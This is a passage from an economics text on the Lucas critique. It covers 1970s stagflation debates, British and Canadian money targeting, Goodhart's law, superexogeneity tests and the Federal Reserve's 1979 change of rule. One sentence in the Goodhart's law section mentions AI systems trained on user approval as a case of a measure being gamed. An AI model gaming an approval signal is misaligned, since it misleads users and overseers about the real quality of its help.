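The economists whose models Lucas had attacked, mostly Keynesians, did not dispute his logic. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) shows that these economists replied mainly with arguments about evidence. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud accepted Lucas's point but thought that people pay attention to a policy change only when it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small examples showed only that the problem was possible. Lucas and Sargent agreed that whether a model's parameters are structural is an empirical question.

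In a 1982 letter to the economist Stanley Fischer, Lucas distinguished the question of whether shifting parameters are a serious problem for evaluating policy from the question of whether they were the main cause of the models' forecast errors in the 1970s. The Keynesians' argument was strongest on the second question.

Their explanation was that the models had almost no oil or food in them. Model builders had neglected oil because it made up such a small share of national output, but its price rose steeply after October 1973. Higher oil prices raise firms' costs and leave households with less to spend on other things, so inflation and unemployment can rise together even if people form expectations as before. When Phillips proposed his relationship, he excluded years when import prices rose very rapidly and the years immediately after them, so the failure of a simple Phillips curve in 1974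 was hardly surprising on his own terms.

Klein tested this explanation on the Wharton model, which he had helped to build. The model produced the usual trade-off when he simulated a change in government spending or taxes, but inflation and unemployment rose together when he simulated a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein ran similar experiments with the model of Data Resources Incorporated, a forecasting firm. Of the shocks he tried, only the energy crisis reproduced both the high inflation and high unemployment of the period. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that he ranked it as the most important cause, followed by farm prices and then monetary policy.

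The Keynesians also had an answer to the charge that their models ignored expectations. By the time Lucas's paper appeared in print, some of the equations in use already incorporated the point that Friedman and Phelps had made. Modellers had known since the late 1960s how to add expected inflation to a Phillips curve, and the large model that the Federal Reserve had developed with two universities included it from 1974. They usually represented expected inflation by an average of past inflation:

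inflation = weighted sum of past inflation + effect of unemployment + effect of oil and food prices

If the weights add up to one, economists call the equation accelerationist. Holding unemployment below the natural rate then makes inflation rise every year, so a government has no permanent trade-off to exploit. This conclusion doesn't require rational expectations or a model of suppliers' decisions.

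Lucas's argument still applies to such an equation, because the weights on past inflation should depend on how persistent inflation is under the current policy. If policy became more inflationary in the late 1960s and 1970s and people adjusted their forecasts, the weights should have changed. Alan Blinder tested this by estimating several simple equations that predict inflation from its own past, using data from 1955 to 1987, and found no statistically significant shift in the weights. He thought that the governments of the 1970s had mostly been unlucky with oil and food supplies, and that economists had accepted Lucas's explanation without checking it.

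Robert Gordon and Stephen King designed a more informative test, because they first checked whether policy had changed. They estimated one equation for the growth of the US money supply and another for inflation, both for 1954–1980. The money equation broke at the start of 1967, but the inflation equation did not. If the 1967 break was a real change of policy rule, Lucas would expect the inflation equation to have shifted too.

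The models failed mainly because they lacked variables that mattered greatly after 1973. With those variables added, similar equations could account for the stagflation, and the weights on past inflation seemed to stay the same even when policy changed. Fischer wrote to Lucas in December 1981 that the bad forecasts had many possible sources, and that he knew of nobody who had connected them empirically with the critique. Lucas replied in 1982 that other faults in the models were no evidence against his point, since there were "a lot of ways to do economics badly". In a 1988 article, Fischer argued that the models had predicted too little inflation after the 1973 supply shock for reasons unrelated to the critique, unless the critique meant only that every model is misspecified.

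The simulations are weaker evidence than the stability tests, though. Klein and Eckstein used models with fixed coefficients, which could show that an oil shock is enough to produce stagflation but assumed, rather than showed, that people's behaviour had stayed the same. Model builders also chose the new oil and food variables after they had seen the 1970s. An equation revised to fit those years will fit them better than the original did, so the improvement is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would have been.

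The first oil shock also came too late to explain the whole breakdown of the Phillips curve. Lucas drafted his paper in April 1973, six months before the shock, and by May he had circulated a version that Goutsmedt and colleagues describe as essentially the same as the published one. In it, Lucas observed that the models' Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. Friedman and Phelps had predicted such a shift from theory alone several years earlier. Model builders who added expected inflation to their equations were in effect conceding that there was no fixed trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

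Inflation and unemployment can rise together without an oil shock. In the US version of Lucas's 1973 equations, extra spending raises output in the first year, and most of the effect on prices comes a year later. If spending booms and then slows, prices can still be rising quickly while output is already below normal. Lucas noted that his model could produce such periods. But a delay of about a year cannot plausibly explain why inflation peaked twice, each time shortly after a steep rise in oil prices.

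The evidence is strongest for Friedman and Phelps, whose argument explains why the fixed trade-off of the 1960s disappeared. Oil and food prices probably explain most of the size and timing of the two inflation peaks. Lucas's more specific claim, that even the weights on past inflation would shift with policy, found little support in the American data of the time. The claim may still be true, because tests on short, noisy series can easily miss a gradual change, and Gordon and King's break in money growth does not prove that the public saw a new policy regime. Policy had also drifted without announcement, and Lucas expected people to learn slowly and unpredictably in that case. The Federal Reserve's announced change of policy in October 1979 would provide a clearer test.

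## Money targets in Britain and Canada

While economists argued over the Phillips curve, several central banks came to rely on another estimated relationship, between the stock of money and total spending. They set targets for money growth, and in Britain and Canada the relationship shifted while they were using it. The British experience led to Goodhart's law, which people often confuse with the Lucas critique. Economists later used money demand as one of the main relationships for testing the critique.

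### Steering spending by the money stock

People hold money, meaning cash and bank deposits, mainly to make payments, so they hold more of it when incomes and prices rise. They hold less when bonds and other assets pay more interest. A simple money demand equation is

log M = a + log S − c × R

where M is the stock of money, S is total income in current prices (which equals total spending) and R is the interest rate on assets other than money. The coefficient c measures how strongly people move out of money when R rises. The term a covers everything else that makes money convenient or attractive to hold.

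Suppose a central bank wants spending to grow by 8 per cent a year. If a and c are fixed and interest rates are steady, money will also grow by 8 per cent. If the monthly figures instead show money growing by 12 per cent a year, the bank can infer that spending is growing by 12 per cent too, and it can raise R without waiting for the spending figures, which take longer to arrive. Higher interest rates discourage borrowing and so slow spending.

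A central bank cannot reliably infer spending growth from money growth if the amount of money people hold for a given amount of spending changes. If banks begin to offer better deposits, people may hold 4 per cent more money for the same amount of spending. Money then grows by 12 per cent while spending grows by 8 per cent, and the central bank raises interest rates unnecessarily.

In *Central Bank Behavior and the Strategy of Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Mishkin compare six industrialised countries and report that central banks often adopted money targets when inflation threatened to get out of control. The banks therefore began relying on the equation in unusual times, so it is hard to tell whether a target caused a later breakdown or only preceded it.

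### Britain from 1971 to 1987

Until 1971 the Bank of England restrained lending mainly by telling banks how much they could lend. The *Chronology of events* in a history of British monetary policy records that its governor, Leslie O'Brien, then announced that the Bank had "increasingly shifted" its emphasis towards the money supply. In September 1971, under a reform called Competition and Credit Control, the Bank dropped the lending ceilings and the banks gave up their agreement on deposit rates. The Bank expected to control money through interest rates instead, and relied on money demand equations that economists had estimated largely with data from the years of ceilings.

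The Bank's broad measure, M3, covered cash and nearly all the bank deposits of British residents. It grew by roughly a quarter in 1972 and again in 1973, much faster than the equations could explain. Loose policy does not explain why the equations failed, although the government did want rapid growth and the chancellor, Anthony Barber, had warned in a Budget speech against quickly cutting money growth to much below 3 per cent a quarter.

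A better explanation is that banks could now compete for large deposits. When market interest rates rose, deposit rates rose with them, so a higher R no longer led people to hold less money as it had before. At times large companies could borrow from one bank and deposit the money at another for a higher rate, which raised M3 without financing any purchases of goods or labour. The estimated c had depended on the old rules for banks, much as the slope in Haavelmo's example depended on how banks set their interest rate.

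Public targets came later. *The long road to 1981*, a history based on official papers, finds that the most senior ministers and officials began to take money targets seriously in 1975 to placate financial markets. Denis Healey, the Labour chancellor, announced a target for M3 in July 1976. The Bank's governor had urged him to adopt it, according to *The 1981 Budget*, and Sir Douglas Wass, the sceptical head of the Treasury, accepted it because of its likely effect on market sentiment.

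The government soon switched to sterling M3 (£M3), which leaves out deposits in foreign currencies. In 1979 the Treasury gave Parliament quarterly figures, printed in Hansard (1979), that add up as follows:

| Period (from mid-April) | Actual rise in £M3 (£ million) | Rise at the top of the target range (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to April 1977 | 2,772 | 4,880 |
| April 1977 to April 1978 | 6,301 | 5,230 |
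| April 1978 to April 1979 | 4,957 | 5,520 |
| April to October 1979 | 3,720 | 2,840 |

Broad money growth was little more than half the permitted maximum in the first year and exceeded it by a fifth in the second. *The 1981 Budget* notes that such experience persuaded many senior officials that an open economy like Britain's could not tightly control broad money.

The Conservative government elected in 1979 nevertheless kept targeting £M3. Its Medium-Term Financial Strategy, published in March 1980, set target ranges for £M3 growth that fell each year for four years. The first range was 7 to 11 per cent, but £M3 grew by about 19 per cent. By that measure policy was far too loose, yet the economy was in a deep recession, and inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983.

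The government gradually moved away from £M3. For 1982–83 it set a single range for three measures of money, as Fforde, then at the Bank, described in *Setting monetary objectives*. The chancellor, Nigel Lawson, gave up on £M3 in autumn 1985, but the Bank was slower to abandon it. Bruce-Gardyne (1986), in *Conversion on the road to Loughborough*, compared the Bank to a woman who keeps her lover's ashes on the mantelpiece. In his 1986 Budget speech, printed in Hansard's *Monetary policy*, Lawson made the growth of total spending central to the strategy.

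He still set a generous range of 11 to 15 per cent for £M3 that year, but £M3 grew by 19 per cent in 1986–87, a Treasury minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1987), while inflation was only about 3 per cent. The government set no broad money target for 1987–88. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2020) ends its account at this point, with the government shadowing the Deutschmark, that is, keeping the pound close to a fixed value in German currency.

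### Canada from 1975 to 1982

The Bank of Canada chose a narrower measure, M1, which covers cash and chequing accounts. In November 1975 it announced that M1 should grow by 10 to 15 per cent a year, and by 1981 it had gradually lowered the range to 4 to 8 per cent. M1 mostly stayed within these ranges. Inflation fell at first, but in 1981 it was over 12 per cent, higher than when the policy began.

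M1 paid little or no interest, so Canadians moved out of it readily when interest rates rose. A modest rise in rates could therefore bring M1 back into its target range without slowing spending much. Canadian banks also introduced daily-interest savings accounts and helped companies move idle cash into interest-paying deposits. People could then make the same payments with less M1, so slow growth in M1 no longer meant slow growth in spending. The Bank of Canada dropped the target in November 1982.

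Britain overshot its £M3 targets in the early 1980s while inflation was falling, and Canada met its M1 targets while inflation was rising. In the equation, *a* had risen for £M3 and fallen for M1. A central bank that expected a money demand equation to shift could not have corrected for the shift without knowing its direction.

### Goodhart's law and how it differs from the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when the equations for M3 failed. In a paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in July 1975, he generalised from this failure, writing that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His evidence was the attempt to control money after 1971, since Britain did not announce its first M3 target until 1976. Goodhart (2006) uses the same wording to assess the European Central Bank. In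 an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called Goodhart's law "a throwaway line in a speech".

Goodhart's sentence does not explain the collapse, which can have at least three causes. The simplest is that banks and their customers move funds into forms that the measure leaves out. Between 1973 and 1980 the Bank of England often used a scheme nicknamed the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing companies' short-term IOUs, which customers with spare cash bought instead of making deposits. Companies could still borrow, but £M3 did not include the money. When the Bank ended the scheme in June 1980, much of this business returned to bank balance sheets, and £M3 rose by about 5 per cent in July.

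The authorities can distort a measure too. *Goodharts law* (2018), a blog post that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own account, points out that officials who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by the firms they regulate. In the early 1980s the Bank of England sold more government bonds than the government needed to finance its deficit. Buyers paid from their bank deposits, which reduced £M3, and the Bank then put the cash back into the banking system by buying commercial bills. These operations made the £M3 figures look better but probably did little to restrain spending.

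A target can also change what people expect, which is Lucas's mechanism. Inflation erodes the value of money, so people who believe a target will bring inflation down have a reason to hold more money. The money supply could then exceed the target because people trusted it. This probably explains little of what happened in Britain. *The long road to 1981* finds that the new strategy had little credibility or support among senior officials by the time of the 1981 Budget, and the public is unlikely to have had more faith in it than they did.

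Finance also changes for reasons unrelated to any target. Cheap computing would have made it practical to calculate interest daily even without a target for M1. In a briefing of July 1986, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1986), the Treasury attributed perhaps £300 million of that month's bank lending to preparations for Big Bang, the deregulation of the London stock market, and warned that financial innovation was making such figures increasingly difficult to interpret. Innovation is hard to separate from evasion, though. Canadian interest rates were high partly because of monetary policy, and high rates made it more profitable to design accounts that let customers hold less M1. The return of funds after the corset is unusually clear evidence of evasion, because an innovation would not have reversed itself when the rule ended.

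Goodhart's law applies to a measure that an authority is trying to control, but the Lucas critique doesn't require a target. A tax credit can break an investment equation even if no official is targeting any statistic. The critique also attributes the break to a change in people's expectations. Goodhart's law doesn't specify a cause, so it also covers the corset, a rule that banks and companies got round without changing their expectations.

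Lucas's narrower claim is more useful for repairing the equation, because an economist can sometimes calculate the new coefficients, as in the example of the firm that hires for government orders. Goodhart's law provides no way to calculate them. It also predicts a more drastic change, since "collapse" suggests that the relationship disappears. Under the Lucas critique, the relationship may settle at a new slope and be as tight as before.

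Goodhart's version may have spread because it seemed simpler than Lucas's, according to the blog post. People now apply it to school exams, where teachers teach to the test, and to AI systems trained on user approval. Many of these cases involve manipulating a measure, so they are not evidence for the Lucas critique.

### Hendry's test

By the 1980s many economists treated the Lucas critique as a reason to reject any equation that lacked a model of expectations. The British econometrician David Hendry and his colleagues treated it as a hypothesis that might hold for only some equations. If policy has changed in the past, the data should show whether an equation's coefficients changed with it.

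Robert Engle, Hendry and Jean-François Richard formalized the idea in 1983 with the concept of superexogeneity. It requires that an economist can estimate the coefficients of interest without modelling how the explanatory variables are generated, and that those coefficients stay fixed when the process generating the variables changes. A money demand equation that meets both conditions is structural with respect to that kind of change, so a central bank could use it to predict how much money people will hold under a new policy rule.

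Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, gives a small model that shows what the test looks for. With all variables in logarithms, and leaving out random shocks,

price level = α × expected future price level + β × money

money = μ × last period's money

The policy parameter μ determines how much of any increase in money lasts. If people know it, they can forecast future money and hence future prices, and the model reduces to

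price level = β / (1 − αμ) × money

If α and β are both 0.5, for illustration, and μ is 0.9, the coefficient on money is about 0.91. If the central bank changes its policy rule so that μ is 0.2, the coefficient falls to about 0.56, because people now expect most of any increase in money to disappear. A break in the equation for money should therefore come with a break in the equation for prices.

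The test for superexogeneity uses this logic in three steps:

1. Estimate an equation for each explanatory variable that policy affects, such as the interest rate or inflation, and look for dates at which its coefficients changed. If there are none, the test cannot proceed, because the data contain no change of policy to learn from.
2. Estimate the equation of interest, such as money demand, and check whether its coefficients are the same before and after those dates.
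3. Add variables that mark the breaks found in the first step to the equation of interest. If they improve its fit, the equation depends on policy in a way that its ordinary variables do not capture, and superexogeneity fails.

Gordon and King's work on American inflation followed the first two steps and found no shift in the equation of interest. Farmer reports that Carlo Favero and Hendry got a similar result in 1992. They found a break in the money supply process but could fit a money demand equation with constant coefficients to the whole period. Their equation included expected inflation, which matters because an equation without expectations could pass the test and still provide no evidence about the critique.

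Favero and Hendry concluded that people did not have rational expectations. Farmer replied that some models with rational expectations also predict no break. If αμ is greater than 1 in his model, many paths of prices are consistent with rational expectations. Future prices then depend on current prices and money through coefficients that contain only α and β, so the coefficients don't change when μ does. People could therefore have rational expectations even though no break occurred. The critique would still not apply, because an equation whose coefficients don't contain the policy parameter is safe to use when policy changes. Farmer concedes that simple markets produce this result only under odd conditions, such as a demand curve that slopes upwards.

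The test's best-known successes concern British money demand, which seems strange after the failures of the 1970s. Hendry and Ericsson (1989), in *An Econometric Analysis of UK Money Demand In Monetary Trends*, re-examined annual data that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had used. They found an equation that fitted better and had constant coefficients, partly by modelling how people gradually adjust their money holdings. But they developed it after seeing the data, and officials in 1971 did not have it. Its coefficients were also constant only for a given level of prices. The equation could predict how much money people would hold at those prices, but inverting it would not give a reliable equation for how prices respond to money, which a government with a money target most needs.

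### How often economists have found a shift

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. They classified each article by type, reason for citing Lucas and any evidence it offered on the critique. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. In their own example, British money demand passed the test for superexogeneity, and they cited many studies with similar results for other relationships.

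The survey is a fair complaint about how economists had used the critique. For nearly twenty years, researchers had cited the critique as a reason to build new kinds of models but had rarely shown that it mattered for the old ones. The survey is weaker evidence that the critique is false, because most articles that cite a theoretical argument do not set out to test it.

T. D. Stanley pooled the published tests in *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) and traced the apparent support for Lucas to badly specified models and to how researchers represented expectations. Once he discounted the questionable models, the support disappeared. That result depends on which models count as questionable, and a badly specified model can hide a real shift as well as create a false one. At least one later test has also gone against Hendry's side. US money demand failed a superexogeneity test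 on data for 1990–2015, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's new policies after the financial crisis.

### Whether the test can detect a real break

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, asked why most economists believed in the critique when the tests gave it so little support. He simulated data from a model economy in which people have rational expectations and the critique is true by construction, so that he could apply the test to data he knew contained a break.

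*Lucas Critique*, an encyclopedia entry by Mollick, describes a design in which the policy rule changes unexpectedly halfway through the sample. The researcher estimates equations for money demand and consumption in each half, then tests whether the two halves differ. In the model, the change of rule shifts the coefficients by a statistically significant amount. This is about the easiest case for detecting a break, since policy changes only once and at a known date. Yet in samples of realistic size, the test usually failed to find the breaks in the policy rule and in money demand together.

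A rough calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a change of policy lowers a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4, and the estimate for each regime has a standard error of 0.07. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the shift itself. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will detect this shift only about 17 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, an economist would need about eight times as much data. If the original estimates used ten years of data from each regime, the economist would need nearly eighty years from each, and few policy regimes last that long.

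A single failure to find a break is therefore almost worthless as evidence. In this example, someone who began with even odds that the coefficient had shifted should still put the chance at about 47 per cent after the test found nothing. Many independent failures would be stronger evidence. If twenty relationships had all shifted by this much, independent tests would miss every shift only about 2 per cent of the time. But many of the published tests reuse the same few British and American series, so the long list of studies in Ericsson and Irons contains much less independent evidence than its length suggests.

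Lindé's result comes from one model, and the test would have more power in an economy where policy changes had larger effects. But Lubik and Surico also attribute the lack of evidence for the Lucas critique to small samples, as well as to changes in the size of economic shocks. If shocks become larger or smaller around the time policy changes, a test that assumes their size stayed the same can miss a real break.

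Favero and Hendry found that the test works mainly when the average level of an explanatory variable shifts, for example when inflation moves from around 2 per cent to around 10. A new policy rule may instead change how long a rise in inflation lasts without changing the average. The test is weakest at detecting this kind of change, which includes most of Lucas's examples, such as income becoming more or less permanent.

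A shift that is hard to detect may be too small to matter, and Mollick notes that Lindé's findings leave open whether the shifts are large enough to spoil forecasts. Researchers could address this by reporting the range of shifts consistent with their data. In the example above, an estimated fall of 0.1 would have a 95 per cent interval from a rise of about 0.1 to a fall of about 0.3. The test would show no significant break, but the data would be consistent with a fall of more than half in the coefficient.

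## The Federal Reserve's change of course in 1979

A test that misses small policy changes might still detect a large one. The clearest large change in modern American data came in October 1979. Paul Volcker had become chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, two months earlier, when inflation was already above 10 per cent. Until then the Fed had steered the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. That October it announced that it would control the growth of money and let the rate move as far as that required. Interest rates became much more volatile, and inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s. In 1982 the Fed returned to procedures similar to its old ones, but it remained less tolerant of inflation than it had been before 1979.

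The new procedures probably mattered less than the Fed's willingness to accept a recession. According to *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation*, which draws on the minutes and transcripts of Fed meetings, the Fed gave up gradualism after 1979 and knowingly risked a recession.

### Rules for the interest rate

Economists usually describe policy on both sides of the change as a rule for the federal funds rate, even for the years when the Fed was aiming at money. Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated rules in which the Fed responds to expected inflation and to the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level that the economy can sustain. One version from their final paper of 2000, as Rudebusch (2002) quotes it in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, is as follows,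 leaving out constants and policy shocks:

1960 to mid-1979: rate = 0.27 × (0.86 × expected inflation + 0.34 × output gap) + 0.73 × last quarter's rate

mid-1979 to 1996: rate = 0.22 × (2.62 × expected inflation + 0.83 × output gap) + 0.78 × last quarter's rate

The last term means that the Fed moves gradually, and the numbers inside the brackets give its full long-run response. If expected inflation rises by 2 points and stays there, the Fed eventually raises its rate by about 1.7 points under the early rule, so the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) falls by 0.3 points. Under the later rule, it raises its rate by 5.2 points and the real rate rises by 3.2 points.

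A response below 1 is dangerous because it can make expectations of inflation self-fulfilling. When people expect higher inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, so they spend more and push prices up. The Taylor principle, named after John Taylor, who popularised such rules, says that a central bank should respond by more than one for one. Romer and Romer estimated that under the post-1979 rule, real interest rates in the late 1960s and 1970s would have been nearly 4 percentage points higher than they were.

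Other estimates differ on what changed. The table adds Taylor's own estimates and those Rudebusch made for each period, using the form of the rule in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999).

| Rule | Periods compared | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarida and colleagues | 1960–79 and 1979–96 | 0.86, then 2.62 | 0.34, then 0.83 |
| Taylor | 1960–79 and 1987–97 | 0.81, then 1.53 | 0.25, then 0.77 |
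| Estrella and Fuhrer's form | 1966–80 and 1980–96 | 1.46, then 1.88 | 1.03, then 0.46 |

In all three rows, the Fed responds more to inflation after the change. But in the last row the early response was already above 1, and the clearest change is the Fed's weaker response to the output gap.

Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, reached a similar result using the forecasts that Fed staff had prepared for policy meetings, rather than figures revised years later. Orphanides estimated the Fed's response to expected inflation at 1.64 before Volcker and only slightly higher afterwards. Clarida and colleagues' comparable estimate for the earlier period was 0.75. The response to the output gap fell by more than half. The Fed of the 1970s was slow to notice that productivity growth had weakened, so it overestimated the economy's room to expand by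 an average of 4.9 per cent of output. Orphanides calculated that this mistake, combined with the strong response to the gap, would have pushed inflation about 4.4 points above whatever rate the Fed was aiming for.

The rule that matters for the Lucas critique is the one households and firms thought the Fed was following. They did not have the staff forecasts, so someone who saw only interest rates lagging behind inflation could reasonably have inferred the weak rule that Clarida and colleagues estimated, even if the Fed's intentions were as Orphanides describes them.

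The estimate of 2.62 for the later rule is also uncertain. Mavroeidis (2007), in *Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy*, re-examined the estimates using methods that remain valid when the data contain little information about a coefficient. The results still showed that policy was too weak before 1979, but the plausible range for the years after 1979 was wide enough to include rules that violate the Taylor principle.

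### Which models held up

If the policy rule changed this much, Lucas's argument implies that equations estimated on data from before and after 1979 should show a break. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) compared two kinds of small model. In the backward-looking kind, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, and output depends on its own past and on past real interest rates. In the forward-looking kind, inflation and output depend on what people expect for the next quarter. Economists had derived forward-looking models from the decisions of optimising households and firms, partly to escape the Lucas critique.

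Estrella and Fuhrer first tested whether the Fed's own rule had changed. They fitted an interest-rate equation to data up to the third quarter of 1979 and used it to predict later rates. Its typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. Yet even though the Fed had announced a change of policy, one of their two formal tests gave only moderate evidence of a break at that date, and the other gave none.

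They then measured how much better each model fitted if its coefficients for inflation and output could change in 1979. For the backward-looking model, an improvement as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 35 per cent of the time, so there was no sign of a break. For the forward-looking models, the probability was 0.15 per cent in the version with more flexible errors and practically zero in the simple version.

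The backward-looking model also fitted far better. After 1979, its predictions of inflation had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, compared with −0.90 for the simple forward-looking model. The forward-looking model failed the stability test only because the average levels of inflation and the output gap had shifted. It fitted so badly that the test could not detect a change in its other coefficients.

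Backward-looking models held up better, but they can't safely be called stable. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model failed too, with a break in 1983 that would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The forward-looking models' failure suggests that a parameter treated as deep can still change with policy if the theory behind it is wrong. It isn't evidence that expectations are unimportant, because a model can represent expectations badly.

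### How far the coefficients move

In a paper published in 2005, Rudebusch asked whether the backward-looking equations could look stable even if the Lucas critique were true. He built artificial economies in which people have rational expectations, changed the policy rule by about as much as the Fed had, and measured how much the reduced-form coefficients changed.

A simple version shows what he was looking for. Output falls by 0.1 per cent when the real interest rate is one percentage point higher. This rate is an average of last period's real rate and the one people expect this period. Suppose inflation was one point higher than usual last period, the Fed had not yet reacted, and people expect the extra inflation to last. Last period's real rate was therefore one point lower than usual.

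If people know that the Fed raises its rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation, they expect this period's real rate to be 0.1 points higher than usual. The average of −1 and 0.1 is −0.45, so output rises by about 0.05 per cent. If the Fed instead raises its rate by 2.5 points, people expect the real rate to be 1.5 points higher than usual. The average is 0.25, so output falls by about 0.03 per cent.

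The coefficient on past inflation has therefore changed sign, as Lucas would expect. But the change is less than 0.1 per cent of output, while the typical quarterly shock to output is about 0.8 per cent in Rudebusch's estimates from US data. People revise their expectations of the interest rate a lot, but the rate affects their spending so little that an economist would hardly notice the difference.

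His main experiment used three versions of a richer quarterly model, in which expectations played a modest, large or extreme role. Each run had 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the artificial data and tested for a break, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules. The conditions favoured detection because the sample covered sixty years, the tester knew the date of the change, and people in the model recognised and believed the new rule at once.

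The test, which has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, found a break in only about 6 per cent of samples in the median case. At best, it found a break in 16 per cent of samples for output and 13 per cent for inflation. The apparent stability across 1979 of backward-looking equations estimated on actual data is therefore compatible with rational expectations.

Rudebusch concluded that the shifts in the coefficients were economically modest. In the version of his model with a large role for expectations, using the policy rules of Clarida and colleagues, the coefficients on past inflation summed to 0.90 on average under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one. The estimated effect of the real interest rate on output went from 0.03 to 0.10. Even so, when he simulated complete models with each set of coefficients under the same policy rule, the economy's path after a shock differed little between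 them.

These shifts are large for some purposes, though. If output stays at its normal level, the total effect of a shock to inflation over time is the initial shock divided by (1 − the sum of the coefficients). That is 10 times the initial shock when the sum is 0.90 and about 3.7 times when it is 0.73. Using 0.03 instead of 0.10 to predict how much a rate rise would reduce spending would give less than a third of the effect. The shifts were smaller in the version with a modest role for expectations, where the sum fell only from 0.99 to 0.95.

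The result also depends on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Rudebusch used an estimate of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.03. When he raised it to 0.2, the test detected the break in up to 45 per cent of samples. He considered 0.2 fairly extreme, but acknowledged that many economists think some decisions, such as business investment, respond more than the usual estimates suggest. The strong response of long-lived investment to bonus depreciation gives that view some support.

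A more awkward limit is that his method required a stable economy under each rule, so he raised the early inflation responses of 0.81 and 0.86 to 1.1, and raised the later ones in proportion. This removed the self-fulfilling inflation that, according to Clarida and colleagues, the old rule allowed. He also left out any fall in the Fed's inflation target, although such tests are best at detecting shifts in averages.

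Lindé's simulations, by contrast, had produced significant shifts in the coefficients. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's artificial economy was of a type that matches actual business cycles poorly, and that its policy rules controlled money instead of interest rates. Taylor had used a method like Rudebusch's in 1989 to compare fixed and flexible exchange rates, and had found small effects. For rule changes within the range of US experience, the evidence leans towards Rudebusch's view. He warned that a backward-looking model could still be unsuitable for judging a rule outside that range.

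### A new rule or smaller shocks

Smaller shocks may explain the calmer economy after the early 1980s better than a new policy rule does. In a 2006 paper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha estimated models of the US economy in which both the coefficients and the size of the shocks could switch between regimes. In the model that fitted best, only the size of the shocks changed. Among the models in which coefficients also changed, the best one limited the coefficient changes to the policy rule. Its regimes roughly matched the periods when most observers think policy differed, but the differences between them were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation. Mavroeidis lists this work as one of several alternatives to Clarida and colleagues' account.

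If Sims and Zha are right, the Federal Reserve's rule changed less in 1979 than the table suggests, so it is less surprising that equations remained stable. But a change of rule can itself change the size of the errors in a reduced-form equation, because each error combines the original shock with people's response to it, which depends on what they expect the central bank to do. Under a weak rule, swings in expectations with no underlying cause add further errors, which disappear when the central bank becomes stricter.

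Lubik and Surico (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated this case, which Rudebusch had excluded. In their artificial economy, the early policy rule is too weak to rule out self-fulfilling inflation. A change to the later rule, as large as the historical one, shifts both the coefficients of a backward-looking model and the variance of its errors. An economist looking at such data could attribute the calm to good luck when policy had produced it. A fall in measured volatility is therefore poor evidence that the rule did not matter, though this does not refute Sims and Zha, who tried to separate the original shocks from people's responses.

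### Changes of rule that people expect

Sims had made a more basic objection in 1982, in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*. Lucas compared one permanent rule with another, but Sims thought that such permanent changes are rare. People know that chairmen, governments and economic theories change, so they assign probabilities to a range of possible rules, and what looks like a new rule may be one they already considered possible. Most policy decisions are smaller and fall within the variation that people expect from the existing rule. Economists can predict the effects of these decisions from past data, because the data include people's responses to similar ones.

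Suppose 80 per cent of any rise in inflation lasts into the next year under a lenient central bank and 40 per cent under a strict one. If people expect either policy to last forever once adopted, a change from lenient to strict lowers the weight on current inflation in their forecasts from 0.8 to 0.4. If they think there is a one in five chance of a switch every year, the weight falls only from 0.72 to 0.48. If they cannot tell which kind of central bank they have and consider both equally likely, it stays at 0.6. Sims's objection therefore implies a smaller shift the sooner people expect another change, but no shift only when they cannot recognise the new rule.

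Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon raised a related objection to Lucas's remedy. Lucas and Sargent recommended estimating how people behave under one rule and then calculating how they would behave under another. But if people have rational expectations and the rule can change, they would have known beforehand that it might, and their behaviour under the old rule would already reflect that possibility. An economist who assumes that people expected the old rule to last forever, and then replaces it, attributes to them a belief that is false within the economist's own analysis. As Grossman summarises the point in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the Lucas and Sargent strategy is vulnerable to the logic of the Lucas critique.

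Grossman's solution was to model why policy makers choose their policies. Economists would then forecast how policy and the economy respond together when the policy makers' goals or constraints change. Lucas's tax example had already partly done this, and Grossman's approach has the same difficulty of estimating how likely a new policy is.

The Fed raised interest rates repeatedly in the second half of 1978, and in February 1979 it told Congress that it needed "a tighter hold" on demand, as Orphanides recounts. Some people may therefore have begun to expect a stricter policy before the Fed changed course in October 1979. Many others did not believe in it for years afterwards. In *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*, Goodfriend and King (2005) argue that the disinflation was costly mainly because it lacked credibility, and they cite long-term interest rates, which remained high and volatile.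 Lenders who trusted the new policy would have accepted lower rates.

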